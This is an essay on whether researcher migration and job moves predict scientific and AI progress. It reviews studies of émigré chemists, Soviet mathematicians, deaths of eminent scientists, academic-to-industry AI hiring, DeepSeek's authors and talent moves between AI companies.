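Selection, meaning that researchers move into topics that would have grown anyway, matters less to a forecaster than to a funder. Suppose that topics which gain 10% more researchers than expected go on to produce 15% more results. With λ = 0.75 in the idea production function, the extra researchers would account for about 7 of those 15 percentage points, and selection would account for the other 8. A forecaster who saw the 10% gain could predict the full 15% increase, but a government that moved 10% more researchers into a topic of its own choosing should expect only about 7% more results.

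To isolate the effect of the people, economists turn to natural experiments, where they usually compare changes in two groups:

effect = (affected group after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

If patents rise from 100 to 160 in the fields that refugees joined, and from 100 to 130 in similar fields, the estimated effect is 30 patents. This assumes that both sets of fields would have changed by the same amount without the refugees. Even a forced move leaves some room for selection, because a government may decide who loses a job but not where they go next.

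### Jewish chemists who fled to the United States

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university staff, and extended the dismissals to Austria in 1938. Of the 535 chemistry professors and lecturers at German and Austrian universities, 93 lost their posts, and 26 of those later worked in the United States.

*German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) compares patenting by US inventors from 1920 to 1970 in 60 patent classes where émigré chemists held US patents and 106 classes where other German chemists held patents but émigrés did not. Comparing these two groups allows for the possibility that German chemists' fields might have grown in America anyway, since German chemists had led the world. After 1933, patenting by US inventors rose by 31% in the émigré classes relative to the others.

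That estimate could still be biased by selection, because many of the émigrés' patents date from after their arrival, when they may have moved into fields that were already growing in America. Moser and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, which used the dismissed chemists' pre-1933 fields to predict which classes would receive émigrés. This gave an increase of 71%.

The higher figure suggests that the émigrés ended up in less promising fields than they would have chosen. The historian Ute Deichmann's account supports this. She reports that American universities accepted biochemists and physical chemists but not organic chemists, and that the chemical company Du Pont turned down Carl Neuberg, a founder of biochemistry, for looking too Jewish.

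Both figures are uncertain. The estimated effect shrank most when Moser and colleagues let each patent class follow its own earlier trend, which suggests that some of the émigré classes were already growing faster. Using the pre-1933 fields of Jewish chemists in Germany would not solve this problem if those chemists had worked mostly in young fields that were about to grow everywhere.

The gain came from Americans who began patenting in the émigrés' fields. Those already patenting there did not become more productive. Most of the newcomers had never patented in any of the 166 classes, so they probably added to chemical invention rather than leaving another part of it. This fits the contagion model.

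The émigrés' own applications for US patents increased around 1937, but teaching takes time, and the Americans who invented alongside them became especially active only after 1940. A forecaster who noticed the émigrés arriving in 1933 would have had four to ten years' warning.

The estimated 31% increase probably reflects the work of a larger group than these 26 people, only 13 of whom held any US patents. Younger chemists who had not yet become professors also fled, and they worked in the same fields. The estimate doesn't cover the physicists who helped build the atomic bomb, because their work was often secret and they rarely patented it.

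### Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States

About 1,050 of some 12,000 active Soviet mathematicians emigrated after the Soviet Union collapsed, and 336 of them settled in the United States. Soviet and American mathematics had developed separately for decades. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American paper on the subject, but only 0.06 for every American paper in statistics. Hardly anyone had expected the collapse, so Americans had not chosen their fields with Soviet competition in mind.

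In *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, Borjas and Doran used this difference to compare American mathematicians whose earlier work overlapped with Soviet specialties to those whose work did not. After 1992, a mathematician with complete overlap published about 0.13 fewer papers a year than one with none. Over 17 years that comes to 2.2 papers, about a third of the 6.8 that the average American mathematician published.

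However, this compares two extremes, and the American doctoral advisers in the data averaged only 0.09 on a scale where 1 means complete overlap. The effect on real groups is easier to see by comparing the number of papers they published each year from 1992 to 1999 with a forecast based on their careers up to 1991.

| Group | Forecast papers per year | Actual papers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter with most overlap | 5,062 | 4,015 |
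| Middle half | 3,519 | 3,607 |
| Quarter with least overlap | 901 | 1,253 |
| All established Americans | 9,482 | 8,875 |
| Soviet émigrés | not included | 371 |
| Established Americans and émigrés | 9,482 | 9,246 |

The Americans with the most overlap published 21% less than expected. The émigrés' papers made up much of the shortfall, and the remaining gap of 236 papers a year is small enough to be due to chance. Borjas and Doran find no evidence of a large increase in total output.

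The evidence for displacement is weaker over a longer period. When Borjas and Doran made a different forecast covering 1992–2008, established Americans published only 149 fewer papers a year than predicted, a difference that was not statistically significant. The total including the émigrés was 284 papers a year above the forecast, which was also not significant. The émigrés published about 430 papers a year by this measure, and the results are consistent with their displacing that many American papers or none.

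Competition for jobs was probably one reason for the losses. In 1991–1992, citizens of eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union took 13% of newly filled mathematics faculty posts, but the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in PhD-granting departments barely grew, from 6,008 in 1990–1991 to 6,147 four years later. Young American mathematicians with research interests similar to those of Soviet mathematicians became much more likely to stop publishing.

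Journal pages and readers' attention were limited too. India received only eight émigrés, but Indian mathematicians whose interests resembled those of Soviet mathematicians lost almost as much output as their American counterparts. Borjas and Doran attribute losses like these partly to competition for space in international journals. A worldwide loss of interest in Soviet specialties could produce the same pattern, although the American result held up when they allowed for a separate trend in each field.

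The newcomers brought useful knowledge. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, told The New York Times in 1990 that a Soviet visitor was helping him with a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years. But there was no general rise in important papers. Among the Americans whose research overlapped most with the émigrés' work, the number of papers in the top 10% by citations fell by about 18%. The fall in the top 1%, which comes closer to measuring breakthroughs, was smaller and may be due to chance. Americans who wrote papers with émigrés avoided the decline in highly cited work, but they did not produce more of it than before.

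### The German universities that lost scientists

The dismissals that sent chemists to America also harmed research in the departments they left. *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (Waldinger, 2016) compares the loss of scientists with the destruction of buildings and equipment by bombing in the Second World War. Losing 10% of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely observations vary), and output remained lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its facilities lowered output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. The dismissal of star scientists did much more damage.

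Waldinger's *Peer effects in science* (2012) studied German universities from 1925 to 1938 and found no evidence that losing colleagues harmed the scientists who remained, even when those colleagues were outstanding. Close collaborators may be an exception. An earlier draft, *Peer Effects in Science* (2009), estimated that losing a co-author of average quality reduced a scientist's output by about 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

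Moser and colleagues report that Waldinger traced the departments' decline to weaker hiring in later years, which could explain the decline even if the remaining colleagues kept working as well as before. Departures may therefore help a forecaster predict who will join a department next, as well as measure what it has already lost.

Ganguli and Waldinger (2023) suggest in *War and Science in Ukraine* that Ukrainian research output has fallen since the war began mainly because of the loss of people.

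### Fields whose leading scientist died

A scientist's death leaves a vacancy without sending the scientist to a rival, so it can show how other researchers respond to the loss. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active in research. For each paper a scientist had published as last author in the five years before death, they defined a subfield as the papers most similar to it in subject, which gave 3,076 subfields.

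The comparison group was 31,142 subfields built in the same way around papers by living star scientists. Each of these papers appeared in the same journal and year as the dead scientist's paper, had a similar number of authors and citations, and had a senior author of similar age.

After the death, papers by the star's former co-authors fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison group, while papers by everyone else rose by 8.6%. Former co-authors had written only about 11% of the papers, so the subfields grew by roughly 5% overall, though this estimate is too imprecise to rule out no growth.

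The additional papers were unusually influential. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ranked in the top 1% by citations, but there was no clear change in the number that ranked in the bottom half. Most of the growth came from researchers who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They worked on its central questions but drew on newer ideas, often from other fields.

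Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders had stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The increase was about 13% in the subfields of the more highly cited stars and 4% in the others, which supports this explanation. Direct gatekeeping by the stars can't explain it, because only three of the 452 had recently served on the panels that judge grants for the US National Institutes of Health, and another three had been journal editors.

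The number of new entrants in these subfields was a sign of important papers. But the entrants were responding to a vacancy, and they did not publish more in total. At least some of their new papers replaced work they would have done elsewhere, so a rise in one subfield could coincide with a loss in another.

### Why the results differ

The studies of chemists and mathematicians conflict less than their main results appear to. Neither found that established Americans in the émigrés' fields became more productive. In chemistry, the gain came from Americans who were new to those fields. The mathematics totals leave out such entrants because they cover only émigrés and Americans who had published before 1990.

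In a separate analysis of doctoral students, Borjas and Doran found that students of Soviet émigrés later published 0.2 to 0.3 more papers a year than students of Americans. But students of Americans whose interests resembled the Soviets' did worse than before, and the overall effect seemed to be negative. The analysis covered each student's output, but not whether the émigrés attracted more people into mathematics.

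Differences in how much room each field had to grow probably explain much of the remaining difference. There is no fixed number of patents, so an American chemist could invent something without taking another chemist's place. A mathematician needed a faculty post and space in a journal, and both were scarce. In the life sciences, a scientist's death left an opening for people who were already qualified to fill it.

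Newcomers also help more when they know something the existing researchers don't. But researchers usually have to work on problems similar to the newcomers' to use that knowledge, which also makes them rivals. In the fields of mathematics that Americans dominated most, only 5% of references were to papers in Soviet-dominated fields, so the Americans who faced the least competition also had the least to learn from the newcomers.

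Findings also depend on which outcomes a study measures and whose work it counts. Patents, papers and highly cited papers are different outcomes, and none of them is the same as a breakthrough with a known date. A study that counts patents by everyone in a field will include the work of new entrants, while one that follows established researchers will pick up the harm that competition does to them. The same migration could therefore appear as a gain in the first study and a loss in the second.

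### Which conditions resemble AI research

None of these studies covers AI, so applying them to it requires inference. AI as a whole has more room for newcomers than mathematics had in the 1990s. Zeki's data show rapid growth in AI hiring since 2022, while mathematics departments grew by only about 2% in four years. AI researchers can also post papers online without waiting for space in a journal, though they still compete for readers.

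The few companies that can train the largest models may be closer to the mathematics case, because their researchers share limited computing power. If a new team gets chips that another team would have used, the company gains only the difference in value between the two teams' experiments. That difference should be largest when the newcomers know how to do something the current staff can't.

Waldinger's result on bombed universities is weak evidence that people matter more than chips. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, point out that universities can readily buy ordinary laboratory equipment, which may be why the bombed departments recovered. A company that lost a large share of its computing power might have much more trouble replacing it.

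Secrecy could also weaken the effect that was strongest in chemistry, where the émigrés' knowledge spread through co-inventors to other Americans, who then entered the field. When a researcher joins an AI company that keeps its methods private, mostly only their colleagues can learn from them. A move to a university or an open research group would be more likely to draw new people into the field, although the results might take years to appear.

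The departure of a leading researcher is also unlikely to open an AI company's work to outsiders the way deaths opened subfields of biology. Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over where research depends on expensive, specialized equipment, and they leave open whether their findings apply to industry. Their results may be a better guide to academic AI research that needs little computing power, including some safety research. A funder who pays researchers there to change topic would still need to count the work they give up as well as the work they begin.

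## Moves from universities to companies and between countries

AI researchers now leave universities mainly because companies offer them more money and computing power. In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton sold Google a start-up from his university laboratory and joined the company with Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, as Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues recount in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (2026). The move came a year after their success with AlexNet, so it was a late sign that deep learning worked, but it came before the transformer and the GPT models.

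### Papers come before job offers

Miserocchi and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether a visible result usually comes before the move. They matched authors at 89 computer science conferences to online career profiles, which gave them job histories for about 150,000 people. In an average year, about 0.6% of university researchers moved to Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft or IBM. Publishing at an AI conference raised the probability of such a move by about 0.8 percentage points, while publishing in another area of computer science raised it by 0.15 points.

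A link between writing AI papers and working for a company doesn't show that the papers lead to the jobs, because people who want to work for a company may choose to write AI papers. Miserocchi and colleagues therefore compared people whose papers were accepted at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) with people whose papers were rejected. ICLR publishes its reviews even for papers it rejects. About 18,000 people in their data submitted to it for the first time between 2017 and 2020. Luck plays a large part in whether papers with middling scores are accepted. When NeurIPS had some papers judged twice in 2014, about 60% of the papers accepted in the first review were rejected in the second.

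The accepted papers were still better on average. To correct for this, Miserocchi and colleagues gave each rejected author a weight of p/(1 − p), where p is the estimated probability of acceptance given the referees' scores and the author's background. A rejected author with p = 0.8 counts as four people, and one with p = 0.2 counts as a quarter of a person. After weighting, the rejected group closely resembles the accepted group in scores, age, education and earlier jobs.

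Having a paper accepted raised the probability of working for a top firm by 2–6 percentage points over the next one to three years. The effect was largest for students and postdoctoral researchers, reaching 9.4 percentage points in the third year. Some of the effect may reflect better work, because the correction for paper quality was imperfect and accepted papers still scored an average of 0.38 points higher on a ten-point scale.

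Some of the movement into top firms therefore follows paper acceptances, which forecasters can look up on the conference website. Where acceptance came down to luck, the extra moves are not evidence of whose research was more promising. However, about 4% of the rejected authors also moved to a top firm. Companies may have seen something in them that the referees missed, but the study doesn't cover whether those hires went on to do important work.

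Among students and postdoctoral researchers, acceptance had a lasting effect on employment at top firms only for men. Women became about 7 percentage points more likely to hold a tenure-track university job one to two years later. The estimates for women are noisy because they rest on only 728 people, but they suggest that counting moves to companies would miss some people whose work had just been recognized.

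The list of top firms leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, so a professor who joined either would count as going to a lesser firm. Miserocchi and colleagues plan to use a list that changes over time.

### Pay and the timing of departures

Akcigit and colleagues linked published papers to confidential US Census records, which let them follow 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021, including those who stopped publishing. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Top pay, adjusted for inflation, rose much faster in companies than in universities.

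| Annual pay of the top 1% of AI researchers, in 2015 dollars | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Gap | $294,000 | About $1.5 million |

Researchers who left academia for industry earned about 63% more three years later than similar researchers who changed jobs within academia. This figure describes a small elite, and the true gap is probably wider because the records leave out unexercised stock options.

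Akcigit and colleagues point out that top pay began to rise sharply around the time of AlexNet. The share of academic AI researchers leaving for industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s. Part of that rise was a recovery from the sharp fall in hiring after the 2008 financial crisis. Still, as in the conference data, a public result came first and a larger flow of people followed.

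They see another turning point in 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. After that, the proportion of academic AI researchers under 40 who left each year for large, established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the proportion leaving for other employers stayed at 2.6%. Some of the increase could come from Google changing category, because a company must be at least 20 years old to count as "established" and Google, founded in 1998, reached that age in 2018. This is unlikely to explain the whole increase, because the proportion leaving for other employers would then have fallen, unless more researchers had moved to the employers still in that group.

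The study came out in March 2026, more than four years after its last observation, too late for its figures to give any advance warning. If the figures had been available in 2021, a forecaster could have seen young researchers gathering in large companies before ChatGPT appeared.

The flow also includes moves to employers other than AI companies, because Akcigit and colleagues count every employer outside higher education as industry, including hospitals. But they miss most paid consulting. The share of academic AI researchers with a second recorded job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, so companies were gaining some of the time of researchers who stayed at their universities.

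### Worse research or less visible research

People who move to companies publish much less. Both studies compare them with others who changed jobs, on the reasoning that people who change jobs differ from those who stay.

| Study | Comparison group | Papers after the move | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miserocchi and colleagues | People who took tenure-track jobs | 57% fewer after five years (46% fewer in AI) | More high-impact AI papers, fewer high-impact papers in other areas |
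| Akcigit and colleagues | Academics who changed jobs within academia | About 65% fewer after three years | 530% more patents |

Few academics patent anything, so the increase in patenting is smaller in absolute terms than it sounds. The probability of patenting in a given year rose by 6 percentage points, while the probability of publishing fell by 30 points.

Miserocchi and colleagues estimate that about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers are lost each year because researchers choose top firms over universities. They treat the estimate cautiously because the people who later joined top firms had been publishing more and more AI papers before they moved, perhaps to get hired, and some of that increase might have faded anyway. If their output would instead have kept accelerating, the loss is larger than estimated.

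Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2025) used OpenAlex data in *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* and found that young, highly cited researchers from leading institutions were the most likely to move from universities to companies. After they moved, their work tended to be less novel and to have less impact. This seems to contradict the increase in high-impact AI papers that Miserocchi and colleagues found.

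Both findings could be true even if the research itself didn't change. Suppose a researcher at a university produces ten results a year, two of them important, and publishes all ten. The researcher then joins a company and produces the same ten. If the company withholds the two important results and four ordinary ones, none of the four published papers is important. If it withholds six ordinary results instead, two of the four are important. Measured by the share of published papers that are important, the researcher's impact would seem to fall from 20% to zero in the first case and rise to 50% in the second.

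Most of the evidence suggests that the research became less visible. The rise in patents shows that at least some inventive work continued, although a company with patent lawyers will file more patents for the same ideas. Changing jobs doesn't seem disruptive in itself. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* found that professors who moved between US universities stayed within about 5% of their earlier publication path. The share of AI researchers working in industry rose by 20 percentage points over two decades, while industry's share of AI papers rose by only five points, from 27% to 32%.

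Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, adds a reason to doubt that contact with companies makes research worse. In a sample of about 9,000 AI studies that released a paper and code, teams that combined university and company authors did better on both than teams from either alone. However, stronger researchers may be more likely to form such teams, and the sample included only public studies.

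The loss of novelty could still be real. Companies have reasons to prefer work that improves a product to work that may lead nowhere, and researchers who follow those incentives would explore less. No one can settle this with published papers, because the comparison would have to include unpublished work.

Researchers who join companies usually publish less, so paper counts are least reliable for forecasting where the most talent has gone. Georgy Flyorov inferred a secret atomic project from missing papers, and an analyst could similarly look for AI researchers who have stopped publishing. This could help the analyst find where researchers have gone, but it would reveal little about how their work is going, because the drop in publishing usually occurs whether or not anything important is about to happen at the company.

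### Professors who left in 2026

The Information reported in July 2026 that well-known professors were leaving universities for AI companies at a faster rate, according to a Chinese summary by Zhang (张), *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*. Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford and Bo Li of the University of Illinois joined Meta that month, and Maissam Barkeshli joined Anthropic. Rahul Jain of the University of Southern California had gone to Google DeepMind on sabbatical in March. Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said faculty departures had risen sharply in 2026.

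A handful of named departures isn't enough to confirm an increase. At the rate Akcigit and colleagues measured for 2021, about 34 of every 1,000 academic AI researchers would move to industry in an ordinary year. The rate for professors is probably lower, because that figure includes students and other junior researchers, but well-known professors have been leaving for about 15 years. To show that 2026 was unusual, someone would have to count departures from the same departments in earlier years.

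The professors' reasons for moving also weaken the case for treating their moves as forecasts based on private information. They move mainly for computing power that most universities can't afford, and everybody knows about that shortage, although the professors might well produce something new once they have the chips.

Some moves have little to do with building AI. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* (2026) reports that Alexander Imas joined Google and that Chad Jones and Anton Korinek joined Anthropic. All three had published research on the economic benefits that very advanced AI might bring. Their hiring suggests that companies want to understand those effects, but it isn't evidence that a technical advance is near.

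All three are on leave from their universities, which makes the flow hard to measure. Someone on leave may still list the university on papers, so bibliometric data could miss the move. It is also unclear how many will return. Gonzalez expects most colleagues who go to AI laboratories on sabbatical to stay, because it would be hard to give up a company's resources and return to working with poorly equipped students. In the Census data, about 70% of the AI researchers who left academia remained in industry within five years.

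### Where AI researchers train and work

Counts of national talent depend on whether they assign researchers to their country of birth, education or employment. Someone who takes a first degree in Beijing and a doctorate at Stanford, then joins Google, can count for China in one table and for the United States in another.

The best-known tracker before 2025 came from MacroPolo, a think tank run by the Paulson Institute. It recorded where NeurIPS authors studied and worked. Its 2024 update reported that 47% of the 2022 authors had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% of the 2019 authors. Carnegie's later count of where top researchers work shows a similar trend.

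The United States has depended heavily on people from abroad. NSPC Batten (2026) reports that over the past decade international students earned more than half of the AI-related master's degrees and nearly 60% of the AI-related doctorates at American universities. These figures don't show how many of those students stayed in the country.

According to the Census records, about 51% of AI researchers in US industry in 2001–2010 were born in the United States, compared with about 45% in 2011–2021. The share born in China rose from 15% to 19%, and the share born in India from 8% to 10%. The total grew from about 7,500 to 18,000, so the US-born group still more than doubled, gaining about 4,300 people. The group born in China gained about 2,300 and the group born in India about 1,200.

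These figures count researchers already in place and stop in 2021, so they don't show how many are arriving now. They do show that American companies came to employ three times as many Chinese-born researchers while China was building up its own workforce. The number of Chinese researchers in the United States is a poor measure of what China has lost, because a country that trains enough people can send many abroad and still have more at home than before.

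### DeepSeek's authors

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivaled leading American systems and shook stock markets. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) then examined the careers of the 223 contributors to the company's five main papers, finding affiliation records for 201 of them.

| Career history | Authors | Share of 201 |
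|---|---|---|
| Only Chinese institutions | 111 | 55% |
| Chinese institution at some point | 197 | 98% |
| US institution at some point | 49 | 24% |
| Chinese institution in 2025 | 171 | 85% |
| US institution in 2025 | 15 | 7% |

Of the 49 DeepSeek researchers with US experience, 31 had spent just one year there. Zegart and Johnston conclude that China can now develop leading AI researchers without sending them abroad, and they call DeepSeek "an early-warning indicator" of America's shrinking advantage in talent.

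An update by the Hoover Institution (2026) added the papers on two later models, V3.2 and V4. The number of authors grew to 356, and 145 of the 271 with known affiliations, or 53.5%, had worked or studied only in China. The people at the center of the company seem to have more foreign experience, since only ten of the 31 who contributed to every paper had worked or studied only in China. DeepSeek may therefore have relied on foreign experience more than the overall percentage suggests.

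The career records probably contain errors. The data come from OpenAlex, which sometimes merges people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston's list of current employers includes Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka, which are unlikely employers for DeepSeek's engineers. Their data also show Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, moving back and forth between China and the United States, although other accounts place Liang's career in China.

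If a DeepSeek author's record has been merged with that of an American scientist of the same name, the combined profile gains a US affiliation and the American's citations. This could help explain why the authors with US ties appear to be the most accomplished, with an average of 2,168 citations in the 2025 study against about 1,000 for all authors. Such errors would also make the share who never left China look too low. Splitting one person's record into several would hide time spent abroad and make that share look too high.

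The update also reports that 70.3% of the internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and it treats this as a sign that the United States fails to keep the people it trains, but the sample can't show that. If 1,000 Chinese researchers train in the United States, 900 stay, and 20 of the 100 who return join DeepSeek, all 20 will have returned even though the United States kept 90% of the original group. To measure retention, a study has to follow everyone who trained in the United States.

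### Whether talent data would have predicted DeepSeek

Zegart and Johnston collected their data in February 2025, after R1 had made DeepSeek famous, so their study can't count as a forecast. They also didn't examine Chinese companies that had failed to produce a leading model. If those companies had similar proportions of researchers trained in China, the proportion couldn't be used to predict which company would succeed.

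In December 2024, a forecaster could have used MacroPolo's figures to support a general prediction that China would become more competitive in AI. This could have corrected a forecast based only on access to advanced chips, which US export controls had restricted. But the figures covered the whole country, so the forecaster could not have used them to predict the company (DeepSeek), the timing (early 2025) or the kind of model (a reasoning model).

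National talent counts would also have produced false alarms. NSPC Batten notes that several forecasters rank both India and China ahead of the United States in AI talent, yet India has not produced models that compete with the best Chinese or American ones. Those rankings may count people who apply AI without doing research on it, but a forecaster would have had to know in advance which definition of talent to use.

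DeepSeek's own author lists were more specific. Its second paper, published in 2024, credited 105 people with research and engineering, and its paper on V3, the model underlying R1, credited 148. That 41% increase within a year might have suggested that the company was on the rise. Total author counts would have been misleading, because DeepSeek changed whom it credited as authors. Its first paper named 53 business, compliance, design and data-labeling staff without making them authors, and 40 of them became authors on later papers.

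Even the corrected count would have given little warning. The V3 author list was published with the model in late December 2024, so it gave no advance notice of V3 and less than a month's notice of R1. By then anyone could test V3 directly. Its performance was far better evidence about the next model than the number of authors listed, so the baseline in the predictive test already contained most of the useful information.

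The later strength of Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, is slightly better evidence that tracking researchers helps predict AI progress. Chinese companies now release the best open-weight models, and a growing supply of researchers probably helped. However, releases from DeepSeek and Alibaba had already shown by the end of 2024 that Chinese open-weight models were competitive, and extending that trend would have given much the same forecast without any data on people. Counts of researchers also could not have shown that Chinese companies would keep giving their models away while most leading American companies kept theirs closed.

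Movement from universities to companies may have contributed to that difference. Jennifer Chayes, who heads Berkeley's computing college, argues that when leading researchers go to companies with closed models, the West becomes less able to compete with China in open ones. For instance, one of Koyejo's doctoral students at Stanford developed Marin 32B, a well-regarded open model, before Koyejo left for Meta. Chinese open-weight models were already strong when the professors moved in 2026, so those moves can't explain the models' strength. The larger number of moves in the previous decade might help explain it, but nobody has measured how many open models those researchers would have built if they had stayed.

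## Moves between AI companies

Researchers who change AI companies often announce it themselves, so forecasters can date many of these moves to the day. The moves also attract bold predictions. When Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, left Google for OpenAI in June 2026, *谷歌Transformer之父跳槽OpenAI，沙泽尔究竟在想什么？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, argued that such moves often foreshadow which technology giant will gain an edge. Finance researchers have tested a similar idea on a much larger sample of moves by ordinary staff.

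### Staff movements and share prices

Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2021) found in *Information dispersion across employees and stock returns* that the movements of ordinary employees help predict share prices. They reason that an engineer who sees a project going badly may look for another job before investors hear about the problem. If investors ignore the departures, the share price will fall later, when the bad news comes out.

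In a working paper on the same research, Agrawal, Hacamo and Hu (2020) describe the test. They collected 1.5 million job records from the LinkedIn profiles of about a million people who had worked at large US companies between 1985 and 2016. For each company and month they calculated:

net outflow = (leavers − joiners) / staff at the start of the month

A company with 1,000 staff, 30 leavers and 10 joiners has a net outflow of 2%. Each month, Agrawal and colleagues ranked the companies by their net outflow in the previous month. They then calculated the return from buying shares in the 25% of companies with the lowest outflow and betting against the 25% with the highest.

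Shares in the low-outflow companies gained 1.81% a month, compared with 1.52% for the high-outflow companies, a gap of 0.29 percentage points. Adjusting for standard risk factors, such as company size, widened the gap to 0.42 points a month, or about 5 points a year. The gap did not reverse later, which suggests the departures reflected real information about the companies.

Departures predicted returns better than arrivals did, perhaps because people know more about the company they are leaving than about the one they are joining. Similarly, *What Do Employees Know?* (Huang, Li and Markov, 2019) found that what employees wrote on a social media platform about their companies' outlook predicted bad news better than good news.

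Two other results seem relevant to AI. The movements of engineers, scientists and middle managers were especially good predictors. The effect was larger, at about 1.1% a month, in the three years after a company went public. OpenAI was preparing to go public when Shazeer joined.

However, net outflows predicted higher operating costs and had no significant link to revenue. If employees mainly know that costs are about to rise, their departures are weak evidence of whether a technical advance is near.

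It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from employees' own judgement. Executives who expect trouble may dismiss staff or stop hiring, which would produce the same pattern. Agrawal and colleagues argue against this explanation because executives' trades in their own companies' shares did not fit it. They also sent a survey to 2,500 people in the data, but only about 400 replied. Those who did said that an employer's prospects had strongly influenced their decisions to join or leave, though they were explaining past decisions from memory.

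An investor might have had trouble using the indicator because its dates come from profiles, which people may not update until months after they change jobs. Agrawal and colleagues got similar results for the years after LinkedIn launched, but this doesn't show how quickly people recorded their moves.

Even if the effect is real, it would be hard to detect among a handful of AI companies. A difference of 5% a year shows up across hundreds of companies because luck averages out. Suppose the gap in annual returns between two companies has a standard deviation of 35 percentage points. A company with a 5-point advantage would then have the higher return in only about 56% of years. With six companies, a forecaster would need decades of data to distinguish the effect from chance.

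The indicator also depends on investors overlooking the information. Huang and colleagues found that employees' outlook predicted returns at companies that attract less attention from analysts and investors. Leading AI companies attract a lot of attention, and investors hear about a famous researcher's departure the same day. Famous researchers also receive offers that ordinary staff don't, so their departures may reflect a rival's budget more than their employer's prospects.

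### Researchers who founded companies

In December 2020 OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving. It said he and several colleagues were planning a project that would probably focus less on products and more on research. They founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because of disagreements over safety. Some of them had helped create GPT-3, so this move also came after a public breakthrough.

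A forecaster who expected the GPT-3 team to build a strong competitor would have had to wait years to be proved right. Anthropic released its first Claude model to the public in March 2023, about two years after its founding, and raised billions of dollars from Amazon and Google. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that by October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score on the Intelligence Index, which the testing company Artificial Analysis calculates from a set of benchmarks.

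The prediction about products was wrong. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI led in AI coding tools for businesses, according to the Chinese technology writer 听雨 (2026) in *诺奖得主、AlphaFold之父投奔Anthropic！谷歌48小时连跑俩大将*.

Shazeer also left Google in 2021, to found Character.AI with a colleague, Daniel De Freitas. Huxiu reports that Shazeer was frustrated by Google's caution about releasing products, including a chatbot called Meena. That caution proved to be a weakness when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and Google had to catch up.

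But a forecaster who predicted success for Shazeer's new company, Character.AI, would have been wrong. In 2024 Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring back Shazeer and some of the Character.AI team, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). As in the stock market research, the move was more informative about the old employer than about the new one.

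After Shazeer returned to Google, he helped lead Gemini, the company's family of AI models, which matched ChatGPT on several tests. By the first half of 2026, Google was falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic again, though Shazeer was still there.

Thinking Machines Lab began with people as accomplished as Anthropic's founders. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started it in early 2025 with several colleagues from leading AI companies. According to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, four of the lab's co-founders left within a year. Two of them, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, joined OpenAI in January 2026. Keenable reports that Zoph has since moved to Google DeepMind and Metz to Meta.

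In October 2026 Anthropic and Meta held the top three places on the Intelligence Index, so Thinking Machines had not yet reached the top three. That is weak evidence of failure, because Anthropic had no public model when it was the same age. It is also hard to tell whether the departures harmed Thinking Machines or people left because it was already struggling. To find out, one would need to compare models from before and after the departures on the same test.

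### Meta's hiring in 2025

Meta ran the largest recruitment campaign. Press counts of these moves differ, but Keenable lists 50 moves among seven companies from January 2025 to August 2026. Of these, 26 were to Meta, including 14 from OpenAI and 10 from Google DeepMind. More than half of the 50 moves took place in June and July 2025. Reuters reported that Shengjia Zhao, a recruit from OpenAI, became chief scientist of Meta's new superintelligence unit.

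In a memo to staff on 30 June 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would start work on models meant to reach the frontier in the next year or so. Meta was starting from a weak position, since its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that April.

The prediction came roughly true, 14 to 15 months after the memo. On 2 September 2026, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 took third place on the Intelligence Index, behind two Claude models (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026). Meta said that it had caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI (Wheatley, *Meta says it has caught up with Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). On 12 October, Meta launched Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56, level with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and behind only Claude Opus 5.5, at 58.

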